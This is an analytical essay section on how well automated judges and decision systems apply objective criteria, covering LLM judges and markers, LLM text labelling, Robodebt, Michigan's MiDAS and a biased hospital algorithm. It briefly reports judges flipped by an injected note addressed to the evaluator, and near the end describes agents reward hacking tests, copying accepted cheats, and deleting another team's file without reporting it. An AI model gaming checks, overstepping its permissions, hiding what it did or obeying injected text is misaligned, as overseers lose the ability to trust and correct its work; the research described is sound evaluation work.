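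The 17 judges tested on both benchmarks, all without reasoning, scored 66% to 85% on JudgeBench and 80% to 86% on untied MT-Bench pairs. So even the late-2026 models without reasoning are mostly better at matching preferences than at identifying the correct answer. Subramanian gives no MT-Bench scores for judges that reasoned first, so it is unclear whether reasoning can also raise agreement with preferences.

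A judge that is accurate on honest answers can still be manipulated. Subramanian changed the wrong answer in each pair by adding a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 0.4% of the correct verdicts from Claude Opus 5.5, 49% of those from Mercury-Decide, a decision model that had scored 80% on JudgeBench, and 77% of those from Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning. Presentation can also mislead a judge when nobody is trying to manipulate it. On another benchmark, most of the decision models lost between 15 and 33 points of accuracy when the worse answer was the more elaborate one.

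### Giving the judge the answer

A judge with a reference answer only has to check whether another answer matches it, not solve the problem itself. When GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer for each JudgeBench question, 11 of the 14 decision models, some of which had scored around 70% without it, reached 90–93%. That is about the same as the best judges with reasoning. The reference may be wrong, but a strong model only has to write it once, and a cheap model can then use it to grade any number of answers.

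A reference answer helps only when there is one answer to match. On RewardBench 2, which also tests whether answers stay focused and follow precise instructions, adding a reference lowered the scores of the four decision models that had done best without it. Jev, for example, fell from 82% to 75%. Matching answers against a reference is probably a poor way to tell which of several correct answers is best.

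Short mathematical answers are almost ideal for automated marking. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested models on problems from South Korea's university entrance exam and used GPT-5 to mark the responses. GPT-5 was given the correct answer and judged whether the model's final answer was equivalent, such as 0.5 for ½. To check the marking, they also wrote fixed rules that extract a whole number from each response and compare it with the correct answer.

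GPT-5 and the rules agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. Most of the 483 disagreements were not GPT-5's errors. In 463 of them, the rules extracted a number from a long response with no clearly marked final answer, and sometimes extracted an intermediate step instead. Where the final answer was clearly marked, the two disagreed on 20 of 44,982 responses.

This is close to the best result reported for an LLM judge, but the task is narrow. The check covers only whole-number answers and leaves out the quarter of responses from which the rules could extract no answer. It doesn't measure how well GPT-5 handles fractions and algebraic expressions, which are the reason for using a language model. GPT-5 also didn't assess the working, so a response with faulty reasoning but the right final answer counted as correct.

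### Marking the working

A reference solution helps much less when judges must mark the working, as teachers do. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' exam answers to 14 problems. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and a rubric that gives marks for each step, and awarded a total. The researchers compared these totals with an expert's, and had a second person mark 50 of the answers with the same rubric. The last column covers 224 solutions that language models wrote for the same problems while imitating students.

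| Marker | Students: same mark as the expert | Students: off by 2 or more | Model-written: off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 41% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 49% | 43% |
| Second person (50 answers) | 82% | 0% | not tested |

These models misjudged between a quarter and a half of the students' answers by at least two marks, even though most people would call marking mathematics objective and the two human markers nearly always agreed. The models can also solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, so the JudgeBench idea that a model's ability to judge answers follows its ability to solve the problems does not hold here.

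When a model gives the wrong mark, it has often still found the student's mistake. In a 14-mark trigonometry question, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x and continued with the wrong function. The expert gave 2 marks. Gemini 3 Pro identified the substitution as a major error but gave 11, because the later steps followed logically from it. In another case, a student found the correct area of a triangle but skipped several steps that the rubric required. The expert gave 9 out of 14, while Gemini gave full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the missing algebra.

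Mao and colleagues reviewed 64 answers on which Gemini was off by two marks or more. Of these, 26 involved a dispute about how heavily to penalise an error, 20 about gaps in the logic, and 18 about missing steps or unusual layout. Marking the working therefore includes judging how many marks to deduct for a mistake. The human markers shared a convention for this, and the models applied a more generous one.

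Changing the prompt didn't fix the problem. Telling Gemini to verify the work before scoring it raised the share of serious errors from 29% to 35%. Gemini and Qwen gave the expert's exact mark less than 40% of the time even when they also saw two marked examples from the same problem. Results also got worse when a prompt told the judge to continue a student's unclear reasoning before marking it, which probably encourages generosity.

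The models' better results on machine-written solutions suggest that familiarity also matters. Students made more varied mistakes, and their next steps were harder for a language model to predict. After 72 badly marked student answers were rewritten in a tidier style, the models' marks for 89% of them were still off by two or more, so untidy presentation explains little of the gap. The study covered only 14 problems and used models from late 2025 and early 2026, so the exact error rates may not apply to other exams or newer judges. But a company that validates a marking system on machine-written answers could easily overestimate how well it will mark students' work.

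### When the answer key is incomplete

A reference can also make a judge too strict. Factual questions often have more correct answers than the answer key lists, and some keys are out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people look up the facts behind 400 answers from a public dataset. They estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks as wrong are correct, while about 4% of those it marks as right are wrong.

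LLM judges that saw only the answer key marked down correct answers that were missing from it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they took an average of 0.16 to 0.20 off correct answers and gave wrong answers 0.03 to 0.07. Feng and colleagues then built a grader that accepts answers matching the key and judges the rest using passages from Wikipedia. It took 0.08 off correct answers and gave wrong ones 0.07. The grader searched using only the question, so a confident wrong answer could not bias the search towards passages that supported it.

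## Does human disagreement on a task predict where models err?

Human disagreement has so far seemed to predict model errors, both in the rater-based measure of Mukherjee and colleagues and in the six-task comparison. In the marking of school mathematics, however, models did badly even though people nearly always agreed. All of these studies covered few criteria or tasks. A better test would measure both human agreement and model error on each of many tasks.

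### Wrong conclusions in 37 tasks

The largest such test comes from social science, where researchers often have to label thousands of texts before analysing them and increasingly use language models to do this. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) replicated 37 labelling tasks from published research using 18 models, from very small open ones up to GPT-4o. With five to seven prompts per task, this produced 13 million labels.

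Baumann and colleagues then checked whether a researcher using those labels would reach the right conclusion. One task, for example, is to label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher might use the labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The team drew up 2,361 such questions and answered each one with the human labels and again with a model's, treating the answer from the human labels as correct.

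A model's labels can show a significant difference where the human labels show none (a Type I error), miss a difference that the human labels show (Type II), or show a significant difference in the wrong direction (Type S). The overall risk is:

risk = (Type I + Type II + Type S) / 2

The sum is halved because the first rate is a share of the questions with no true difference, while the other two are shares of the questions with a true difference. For GPT-4o the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, which gives a risk of 31%. A model that gave every text the same label would never find a difference and would have a risk of 50%, about the same as the smallest models in the study. Even researchers who used 1,000 human labels and no model would have a risk of about 20%, because a sample that small misses some real differences.

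The risk was about 5% when the larger models detected humour, but over 65% for some models on tasks including classifying the ideology of politicians' tweets, identifying how political issues were framed, and judging the accuracy of statements in machine-written biographies. This is nearly the opposite of what the rule of thumb predicts. Humour is a standard example of subjectivity, whereas Baumann and colleagues treat the ideology label as objectively correct, and anyone with the right sources can check a biography.

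### How strong is the null result?

Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between this risk and human agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (p > 0.1). They advise against using human agreement to decide whether a model can do the labelling.

The test behind that advice is much weaker than a test on 37 tasks should be. Alpha can be calculated only when texts have more than one human label, so it exists for only about 22 of the tasks. Humour and politicians' tweets, which are near opposite ends of the risk range, have no alpha. In most of the tasks that have an alpha, it is exactly 1, because the researchers had removed every text on which the annotators disagreed in order to get clean labels. As a result, implicit hate speech and the emotions in Reddit comments count as tasks with perfect human agreement.

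Only five tasks have an alpha below 1.

| Task | Krippendorff's alpha | GPT-4o's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of Stack Exchange requests | 0.26 | 32% |
| Politeness of Wikipedia requests | 0.38 | 18% |
| Economic ideology of manifesto sentences | 0.71 | 14% |
| Social ideology of manifesto sentences | 0.75 | 30% |
| Policy issue of manifesto sentences | 0.86 | 38% |

The risk doesn't fall as agreement rises, but five tasks are far too few to establish a trend. Among the tasks with an alpha of 1, GPT-4o's risk was 7% for deciding whether news articles were relevant and 51% for identifying frames in 150 tweets. Recorded agreement can't explain that difference, because it was the same for both tasks.

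Even a larger set of tasks might have missed a real relationship. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study of 37 tasks would find it significant only about 44% of the time, and a study of 22 tasks about 27%. Removing the disputed texts makes a relationship even harder to find, because human disagreement would lower a model's score most directly on those texts. The study is therefore little evidence that disagreement is irrelevant. It is stronger evidence against the idea that agreement is enough to ensure correct conclusions, because the models often led to wrong ones even on texts that annotators had labelled unanimously.

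### Wrong labels and wrong conclusions

A model can label most texts correctly and still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. Suppose two parties each post 500 tweets, of which 50 are hostile. Model A mislabels 20% of the tweets at random. It flags about 130 from each party, so a researcher will usually conclude, correctly, that the parties are equally hostile. Model B mislabels only 3% of the tweets, but all 30 errors are harmless tweets from the same party. It flags 80 tweets from that party and 50 from the other, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.005), so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the first party is more hostile.

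Something similar happened in the replications. On a task that used schoolchildren's essays from 1969, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy, but had a risk of 50%. Within a task, risk was generally lower when labels were more accurate, but the correlation ranged from −0.46 to almost zero.

Some of the "wrong" conclusions are also less serious than others. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the model has missed a significant difference, even though the two estimates may be nearly the same. Baumann and colleagues found that the estimate from GPT-4o's labels differed significantly from the estimate from the human labels in 61% of its wrong conclusions, but not in the other 39%.

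They also looked for what predicted a wrong conclusion in 1.4 million analyses, and all their predictors together explained 15% of the variation. More than half of that 15% came from whether the human labels showed a difference at all, about a fifth from which task it was, and 8% from the accuracy of the labels. Much of the risk, then, depends on the research question. That matters to a political scientist, but a platform that removes posts one at a time needs to know how many labels are wrong, which this measure of risk doesn't show.

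### Synthetic training data

An earlier experiment did find this relationship, unlike the replications. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write thousands of example texts, such as spam emails and humorous remarks, for ten classification tasks. They trained some small classifiers on these texts and others on real ones, then compared how well the two groups sorted real test data.

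Fifty-four crowd workers ranked the tasks by subjectivity by comparing pairs and choosing the more objective task in each. They ranked sorting news by topic as the most objective. Training on synthetic text lowered one type of classifier's accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points on the four most objective tasks and 24 points on the other six. Its accuracy on humour detection fell from 97% to 62%.

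Crowd workers also labelled a sample of texts from each task. Across the ten tasks, the correlation between their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) and the loss of accuracy is about −0.65. This is a new calculation from the published figures, and with ten tasks it only just reaches statistical significance, but the loss tends to be larger where workers agree less, as the rule of thumb predicts.

The humour result shows why this isn't evidence that machines judge subjective matters badly. The crowd workers barely agreed on which texts were humorous (alpha 0.06), yet a classifier trained on real examples matched the dataset's labels 97% of the time. The classifier trained on GPT-3.5's synthetic texts did worse because those texts were unrepresentative. When the researchers showed GPT-3.5 some real texts to imitate, the gap between the two classifiers shrank from 35 points to 10. On irony, the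 classifier trained on synthetic texts written this way beat the one trained on real texts by 8 points.

Humour was therefore among the worst tasks in this experiment and the safest in the later replications. The two used different texts. They were also open to different errors, because in 2023 a model had to invent a realistic range of jokes and non-jokes, whereas Baumann and colleagues only asked models to recognise them.

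Li and colleagues also found that within eight of the ten tasks, a classifier trained on synthetic text was more accurate on the texts that people agreed about. They set a minimum level of agreement, raised it step by step and recalculated accuracy on the remaining texts. The resulting rank correlations, often above 0.85, make the pattern look more consistent than it is, because each step reuses most of the same texts. Part of the pattern also comes from the labels, since even an excellent classifier will often miss a label on which people were almost evenly split.

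The two exceptions were detecting sarcasm in news headlines and classifying the tone of financial news. Accuracy on both was low whether or not people agreed. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the political and financial knowledge to write good examples, which would be a cause unrelated to subjectivity.

### Can errors be divided between the task and the model?

If some errors come from ambiguity in the task, a better model should not remove them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to separate these errors from the ones that a model makes through its own limitations. They used four tasks from education:

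- classifying learning objectives by Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of thinking skills
- classifying a tutor's moves in a mathematics dialogue
- rating how far a teacher builds on what a student has said
- rating the grammar of sentences by language learners

GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 each labelled 150 items per task. Two graduate students who had not helped to create the official labels worked through a smaller sample with the same instructions. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if people and the model make the same kind of error, part of the model's error must come from the task. If H is the human error rate and M is the model's, they calculate:

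task-driven error = M × H / (H + M)

The rest of M counts as model-specific. They apply the formula separately to what they call boundary errors (labels one level off) and conceptual errors (labels two or more levels off).

GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, mainly because it made fewer model-specific errors. The task-driven part of the error differed by less than one percentage point between the two models. Better prompts had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts can do little about ambiguity in the task.

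The formula produces much of this result by itself. Suppose people make boundary errors on 20% of items, an older model on 40% and a newer one on 30%. The task-driven part is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 13.3%, for the older model and 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 12%, for the newer one. The model-specific part falls from 26.7% to 18%, so 8.7 of the 10 points of improvement count as model-specific, even though the formula uses no information about why either model erred. Whenever a model errs more often than people do, at least three-quarters of a small improvement will count as model-specific. The supposedly unavoidable task-driven part would also fall to zero if a future model made no errors.

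The human labels may be more informative than the formula about where models err. Overall human agreement did not consistently predict model accuracy, but the models did worse on tasks where people made more conceptual errors. Boundary errors seemed easier to fix. On the task about teachers building on students' remarks, where most human errors were only one level off, refining the prompt with 200 labelled examples substantially improved the model. On tutoring moves, where human errors were mostly conceptual, prompting helped very little. This may be because examples can show where a "2" ends and a "3" begins but can't settle what a category is supposed to mean. The study covered only four tasks and two annotators, and its main results used 20 human-labelled items per task, so the link between conceptual errors and model accuracy is still a hypothesis worth testing.

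### GPT-4o and the human upper bound

JUDGE-BENCH covers a wider range of tasks and is separate from the similarly named JudgeBench test of correct and incorrect answers. For JUDGE-BENCH, described in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled 20 existing datasets of human judgments and had 11 models make the same judgments. The models are now old, but the collection allows a direct comparison between human agreement and model performance.

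For datasets that recorded individual ratings, the researchers estimated an upper bound, which is the average agreement between one rater and the combined verdict of all raters. They measured this agreement with kappa for categories and with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, for graded scores. The table lists all 14 sets of judgments with an upper bound.

| Judgment | Statistic | Upper bound | Krippendorff's alpha | GPT-4o |
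|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of logical reasoning | Kappa | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Persona Chat replies, categories | Kappa | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| English–German translation | Spearman | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Plausible replies in phone calls | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Plausible replies in written dialogue | Spearman | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
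| Quality of recipes | Spearman | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Quality of news summaries | Spearman | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Chinese–English translation | Spearman | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Persona Chat replies, graded | Spearman | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Topical Chat replies, categories | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Topical Chat replies, graded | Spearman | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Safety of chatbot replies, 350 conversations | Kappa | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.22 |
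| Safety of chatbot replies, 990 conversations | Kappa | 0.27 | 0.14 | −0.24 |

In these 14 rows, the evidence that human disagreement predicts GPT-4o's score depends largely on two safety rows, both from a dataset called DICES. The score has a correlation of 0.68 with the upper bound across all the rows, but only 0.22 without those two. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining twelve runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the data fit anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. Bavaresco and colleagues don't report the 0.68 figure, which is calculated from their scores and mixes two statistics that aren't strictly comparable.

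The negative safety scores mean that GPT-4o agreed with people less often than chance. Bavaresco and colleagues explain that people could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", and the models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe". A model with that tendency would score badly even if every human rater agreed that a conversation was safe. The two rows that produce most of the correlation may therefore reflect this tendency more than the difficulty of the question.

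The upper bound also makes DICES look more contentious than it is. It compares each rater with a combined verdict that includes their own score, which inflates agreement when there are few raters. Most of the other datasets had about three raters per item, and even if three people gave completely unrelated scores, each would have a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.58, with their average. DICES had roughly 70 to 120 raters per conversation, so its upper bound is barely inflated. By Krippendorff's alpha, which doesn't have this bias, people agreed slightly more about safety than about news summaries or Chinese–English translations. Using alpha instead of the upper bound gives a correlation of 0.47 when the safety rows are included and 0.37 when they are excluded. Neither is statistically significant.

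### When people agree and models don't

The first row of the JUDGE-BENCH table shows most clearly that a task can be unsafe to automate even when humans agree on it. Annotators read answers to propositional logic problems and decided whether the reasoning was sound. They agreed perfectly, and soundness in propositional logic is about as objective as a criterion can be. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.42, and Mixtral 8x22B, another leading model of the time, scored 0.02, barely better than chance.

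Today's models are far better at logic, so the successors to these judges would probably do well on this dataset. But newer models still err on tasks where people agree. The older models probably couldn't follow the logic well enough, whereas the newer models that marked school mathematics often didn't share the human markers' convention for penalising mistakes. People can agree because the answer is easy to check or because they have the same training, and an agreement statistic doesn't distinguish between the two.

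Conversely, a model can follow the raters' consensus fairly well even if each rater's scores predict it poorly. Raters had an alpha of only 0.11 on the quality of news summaries, yet GPT-4o's correlation with their combined scores was 0.59.

### What each study measured

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies counted different things as errors. When researchers score a judge against individual people, as in the Indian-language study, human disagreement lowers the score partly by arithmetic, because noisy ratings limit how closely any machine can agree with them. Baumann and colleagues removed disputed texts and scored conclusions about groups, which eliminated most of this effect. In their synthetic-data experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 could write realistic examples, which is a different skill from judging them.

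The evidence supports treating human disagreement on a task as a warning that models may err, but it doesn't support assuming that a model will be accurate wherever people agree. When people disagree, someone has to decide whose standard the model should follow. The model still has to be tested on tasks where people agree, because it may lack the necessary knowledge or use a different convention.

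Disagreement is probably also more useful for sorting cases than for sorting tasks. A task's average includes both easy and hard cases, and the 2023 classifiers usually did worse on the texts that people disagreed about. An organisation that has several people label a sample can therefore compare the model's errors on unanimous and disputed cases. Many errors on the disputed cases may mean only that the standard is unsettled. Errors on the unanimous cases are harder to explain that way, and a single accuracy figure for the whole task would not separate the two kinds of error.

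## Why do automated decisions on objective criteria go wrong?

GPT-4o judged logical soundness badly because the task was too hard for it. But much simpler programs have also failed on objective criteria, sometimes even when their arithmetic was correct. Well-known cases can't tell us how often this happens, because inquiries are held into benefit systems that fail. But we can use these cases to see how such a system can go wrong and whether its criterion was as objective as it looked.

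### A year's income spread over 26 fortnights

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on recipients' earnings in each fortnight, which they reported themselves. The scheme compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights, recalculated the benefit from that average and demanded the difference.

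A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student works for the first half of the tax year, earning $2,000 a fortnight, and does not claim the benefit. She then returns to her studies, earns nothing and correctly receives $500 in each of the next 13 fortnights.

Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 over all 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $1,000 in a fortnight would lose half of $900, or $450, and receive $50. Averaging therefore makes it look as if she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850, when she owes nothing.

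Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the public inquiry into Robodebt, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings through the year. Earnings are unlikely to be stable for many people without standard full-time hours, especially students, since the academic and tax years don't coincide.

The error doesn't always favour the government. In the table, the same invented rule applies to three people who claim benefits all year and each earn $13,000.

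| Pattern of earnings | Correct benefit for the year | Benefit by averaging | Apparent debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 every fortnight | $7,800 | $7,800 | None |
| $1,000 in 13 fortnights, nothing in 13 | $7,150 | $7,800 | None (seems underpaid by $650) |
| $2,600 in 5 fortnights, nothing in 21 | $10,500 | $7,800 | $2,700 |

Averaging gives the correct benefit for the person with steady earnings. The person with 13 fortnights of work can't use the $100 allowance in the fortnights without any, but averaging applies it to all 26, which adds $650 to the calculated benefit. The person who earned $2,600 at a time received no benefit in those fortnights, and earnings beyond the amount that reduced it to zero had no further effect. Averaging moves those excess earnings into fortnights without work, where they do reduce the benefit.

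If the people running the scheme had trusted its calculations, they would have paid the second person. The Australian Academy of the Humanities similarly argues that a system could have compensated people automatically for underpayments, but that this would not have suited the scheme's revenue goals.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", according to Mortgage Business, which puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). It stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, according to the summary of the commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt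 based even partly on averaging.

The scheme also lost money. *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens political party, contrasts suggested savings of A$1.5 billion with the Commission's estimate of a net cost of A$565 million. Refunds account for much of this cost, but the savings were doubtful from the start. In extracts from its report published by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, the Commission points out that a mismatch in the figures did not necessarily mean an overpayment. Staff had also already reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files for each year and had probably found most of the real overpayments.

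The legal criterion in Robodebt was objective, since what a person should have received in a given fortnight could be worked out from their payslips. But the scheme relied on an average of annual income. LSJ, a legal magazine, explains that the agency had to be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure can't establish. An auditor who checked only whether the software averaged correctly would have found nothing wrong.

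### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake over a shorter period. Its automated system, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time. According to the Associated Press (2017), that figure refers to cases in which the computer system made the determination.

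That rate should not be applied to all 53,633 cases, because the error rate evidently varied a lot between the groups of cases reviewed. In a progress report on a review of 28,000 cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said it had checked 14,454 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%.

In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. The quarterly record shows $6,000, which averages about $460 a week. The claimant then appears to have hidden wages earned during the seven weeks on benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages. By the agency's figures, about a third of the fraud findings it had reviewed by then relied on averaged wages and were reversed.

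A reversal didn't always prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which the agency often struggled to get. Some claimants may have hidden wages that the agency could no longer prove. The reversal rate therefore measures the share of findings that lacked adequate evidence, not the share of accused people who were honest. The same caution may apply to the 93%.

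Under the original process, the missing evidence had counted against the claimant. Several claimants alleged, as a federal appeals court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), that the system sent a questionnaire to people it had flagged and found fraud by default if they didn't answer within ten days. An honest claimant who never saw the questionnaire would therefore have been treated the same as one who had lied.

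Robodebt similarly shifted the burden of proof. APRA, Australia's financial regulator, reports in its overview *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) that the debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who received a notice in 2016 might have needed five-year-old payslips to disprove it. The debt letters also didn't explain how the government had calculated the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so recipients could not easily tell whether it was wrong.

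The Michigan criterion was less objective than the Australian one. Payroll records can show whether someone worked in a particular week, but fraud also requires intent to mislead, which no record can settle. A claimant may have misunderstood the form, or an employer may have reported the wrong dates. MiDAS treated a mismatch in the data, or a claimant's silence, as evidence of intent.

In August 2015, the agency stopped using the computer to decide potential fraud cases and assigned them to trained staff. When it completed its review in August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

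### Medical costs in place of medical needs

A formula can also measure the wrong thing even when its data are accurate and nobody has to disprove its result. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from specialist nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

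The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration for the programme. The score was meant to identify people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. They used cost as a measurable proxy for need.

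Cost was a plausible measure of medical need because sick people tend to cost more, but it can understate the needs of patients with poor access to care. Suppose two patients have the same three chronic illnesses, but one sees doctors less often because the clinic is far away. If that patient's care costs $7,000 a year and the other's costs $9,000, a perfect prediction of cost will rank the patient with worse access lower.

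Obermeyer and colleagues tested for this with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. They compared the number of active chronic conditions in patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. A count of diagnoses may miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, but laboratory and clinical measurements, such as those for diabetes and blood pressure, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

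The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Care for Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate cost prediction gave Black patients a lower score than their health warranted.

To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

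The researchers also trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

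Cost is an objective criterion, since anyone can add up the bills. Health need is harder to define. Doctors may reasonably disagree about whether a patient with several mild illnesses needs more help than one with a single severe illness, or whether places should go to the people who would benefit most. The number of chronic conditions is a better proxy for need than cost, but still only a proxy. The algorithm predicted cost accurately, but health need was what mattered to patients, and nobody had agreed on how to assess it.

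Changing the target made a large difference because a formula optimizes for its target, and the researchers could rerun it on the same patients. Retraining a few thousand doctors with the same bias would be much harder, so the result doesn't count against formulas in general.

### Code that passes its tests

AI agents that write software can adapt their work to the criterion used to judge it, whereas a patient's medical bills don't change in order to raise a risk score. The criterion is usually a set of automated tests. Each test runs the code on a particular input and checks the output, so two people who run it on the same code should get the same result.

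SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automated tests determine whether it counts as a solution. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the test results with the judgments of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts.

Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR told them to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, which made the review slightly easier than usual.

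METR also resubmitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so their judgments often differed from the original decisions. METR allowed for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that an acceptance rate of 34% would count as 50%. The models' average score was 35 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers before this adjustment, and 24 points higher after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the inconsistency.

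The projects had already accepted the human-written patches, so a maintainer may have recognised some and approved them with little scrutiny. If so, the true baseline is below 68%, and the adjusted gap should be smaller.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Those judgments are partly a matter of opinion, so a defender of the rule of thumb could fairly say that the machine failed on the subjective part of the job. The maintainers rejected other patches because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. Those faults are checkable, but the tests didn't check for them.

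Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI says developers often write them to validate one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and would have accepted a patch for only one problem. The agents in the study had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and newer models may do better.

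The agents may not have cheated on any of these rejected patches. An agent can write code in good faith that passes incomplete tests but is still unfit for use. Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, means satisfying the check without doing the work. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests use three lists. An agent could write a program that stores the three correct answers and returns whichever one the test expects. That program would pass every test but fail on other lists.

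Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who then saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When the cheat was labelled as rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% still cheated. Catching a bad submission may therefore not be enough to prevent further cheating if other agents can read it.

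How often agents cheat now depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from testing 20 models on 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimates are imprecise. For example, one model had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

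Gray Swan's definition covers gaming a test, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent succeeded on the objective measure, which was the amount of free space.

Because all the models were tested on the same scenarios, differences in the criteria can't explain the wide range of rates. The same automated check may be adequate for one model's work and nearly useless for another's. A company that switches to a cheaper agent should therefore retest its checks, even if the task and the tests stay the same.

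### Did only the implementation fail?

People who favour automation can blame these failures on human error. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina argues that "it is not the machine that failed" but the people who misjudged what it could do. On this view, Robodebt would have worked with fortnightly income, MiDAS with weekly wages, and the hospital algorithm with a better target, so their failures are not an argument against automating objective criteria.

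None of these criteria made failure inevitable. The 84% reduction in the hospital algorithm's bias is strong evidence of this, and so are the coding agents that hardly ever cheat. This also fits older comparisons of formulas with experts, in which simple rules did well when researchers chose sensible inputs and checked them against real outcomes.

But if "implementation" means writing software that follows its specification, the reply is wrong about Robodebt. A flawless program would have produced the same debts, because the government had chosen averaging as the method. The hospital algorithm likewise predicted costs, as its developers had designed it to do.

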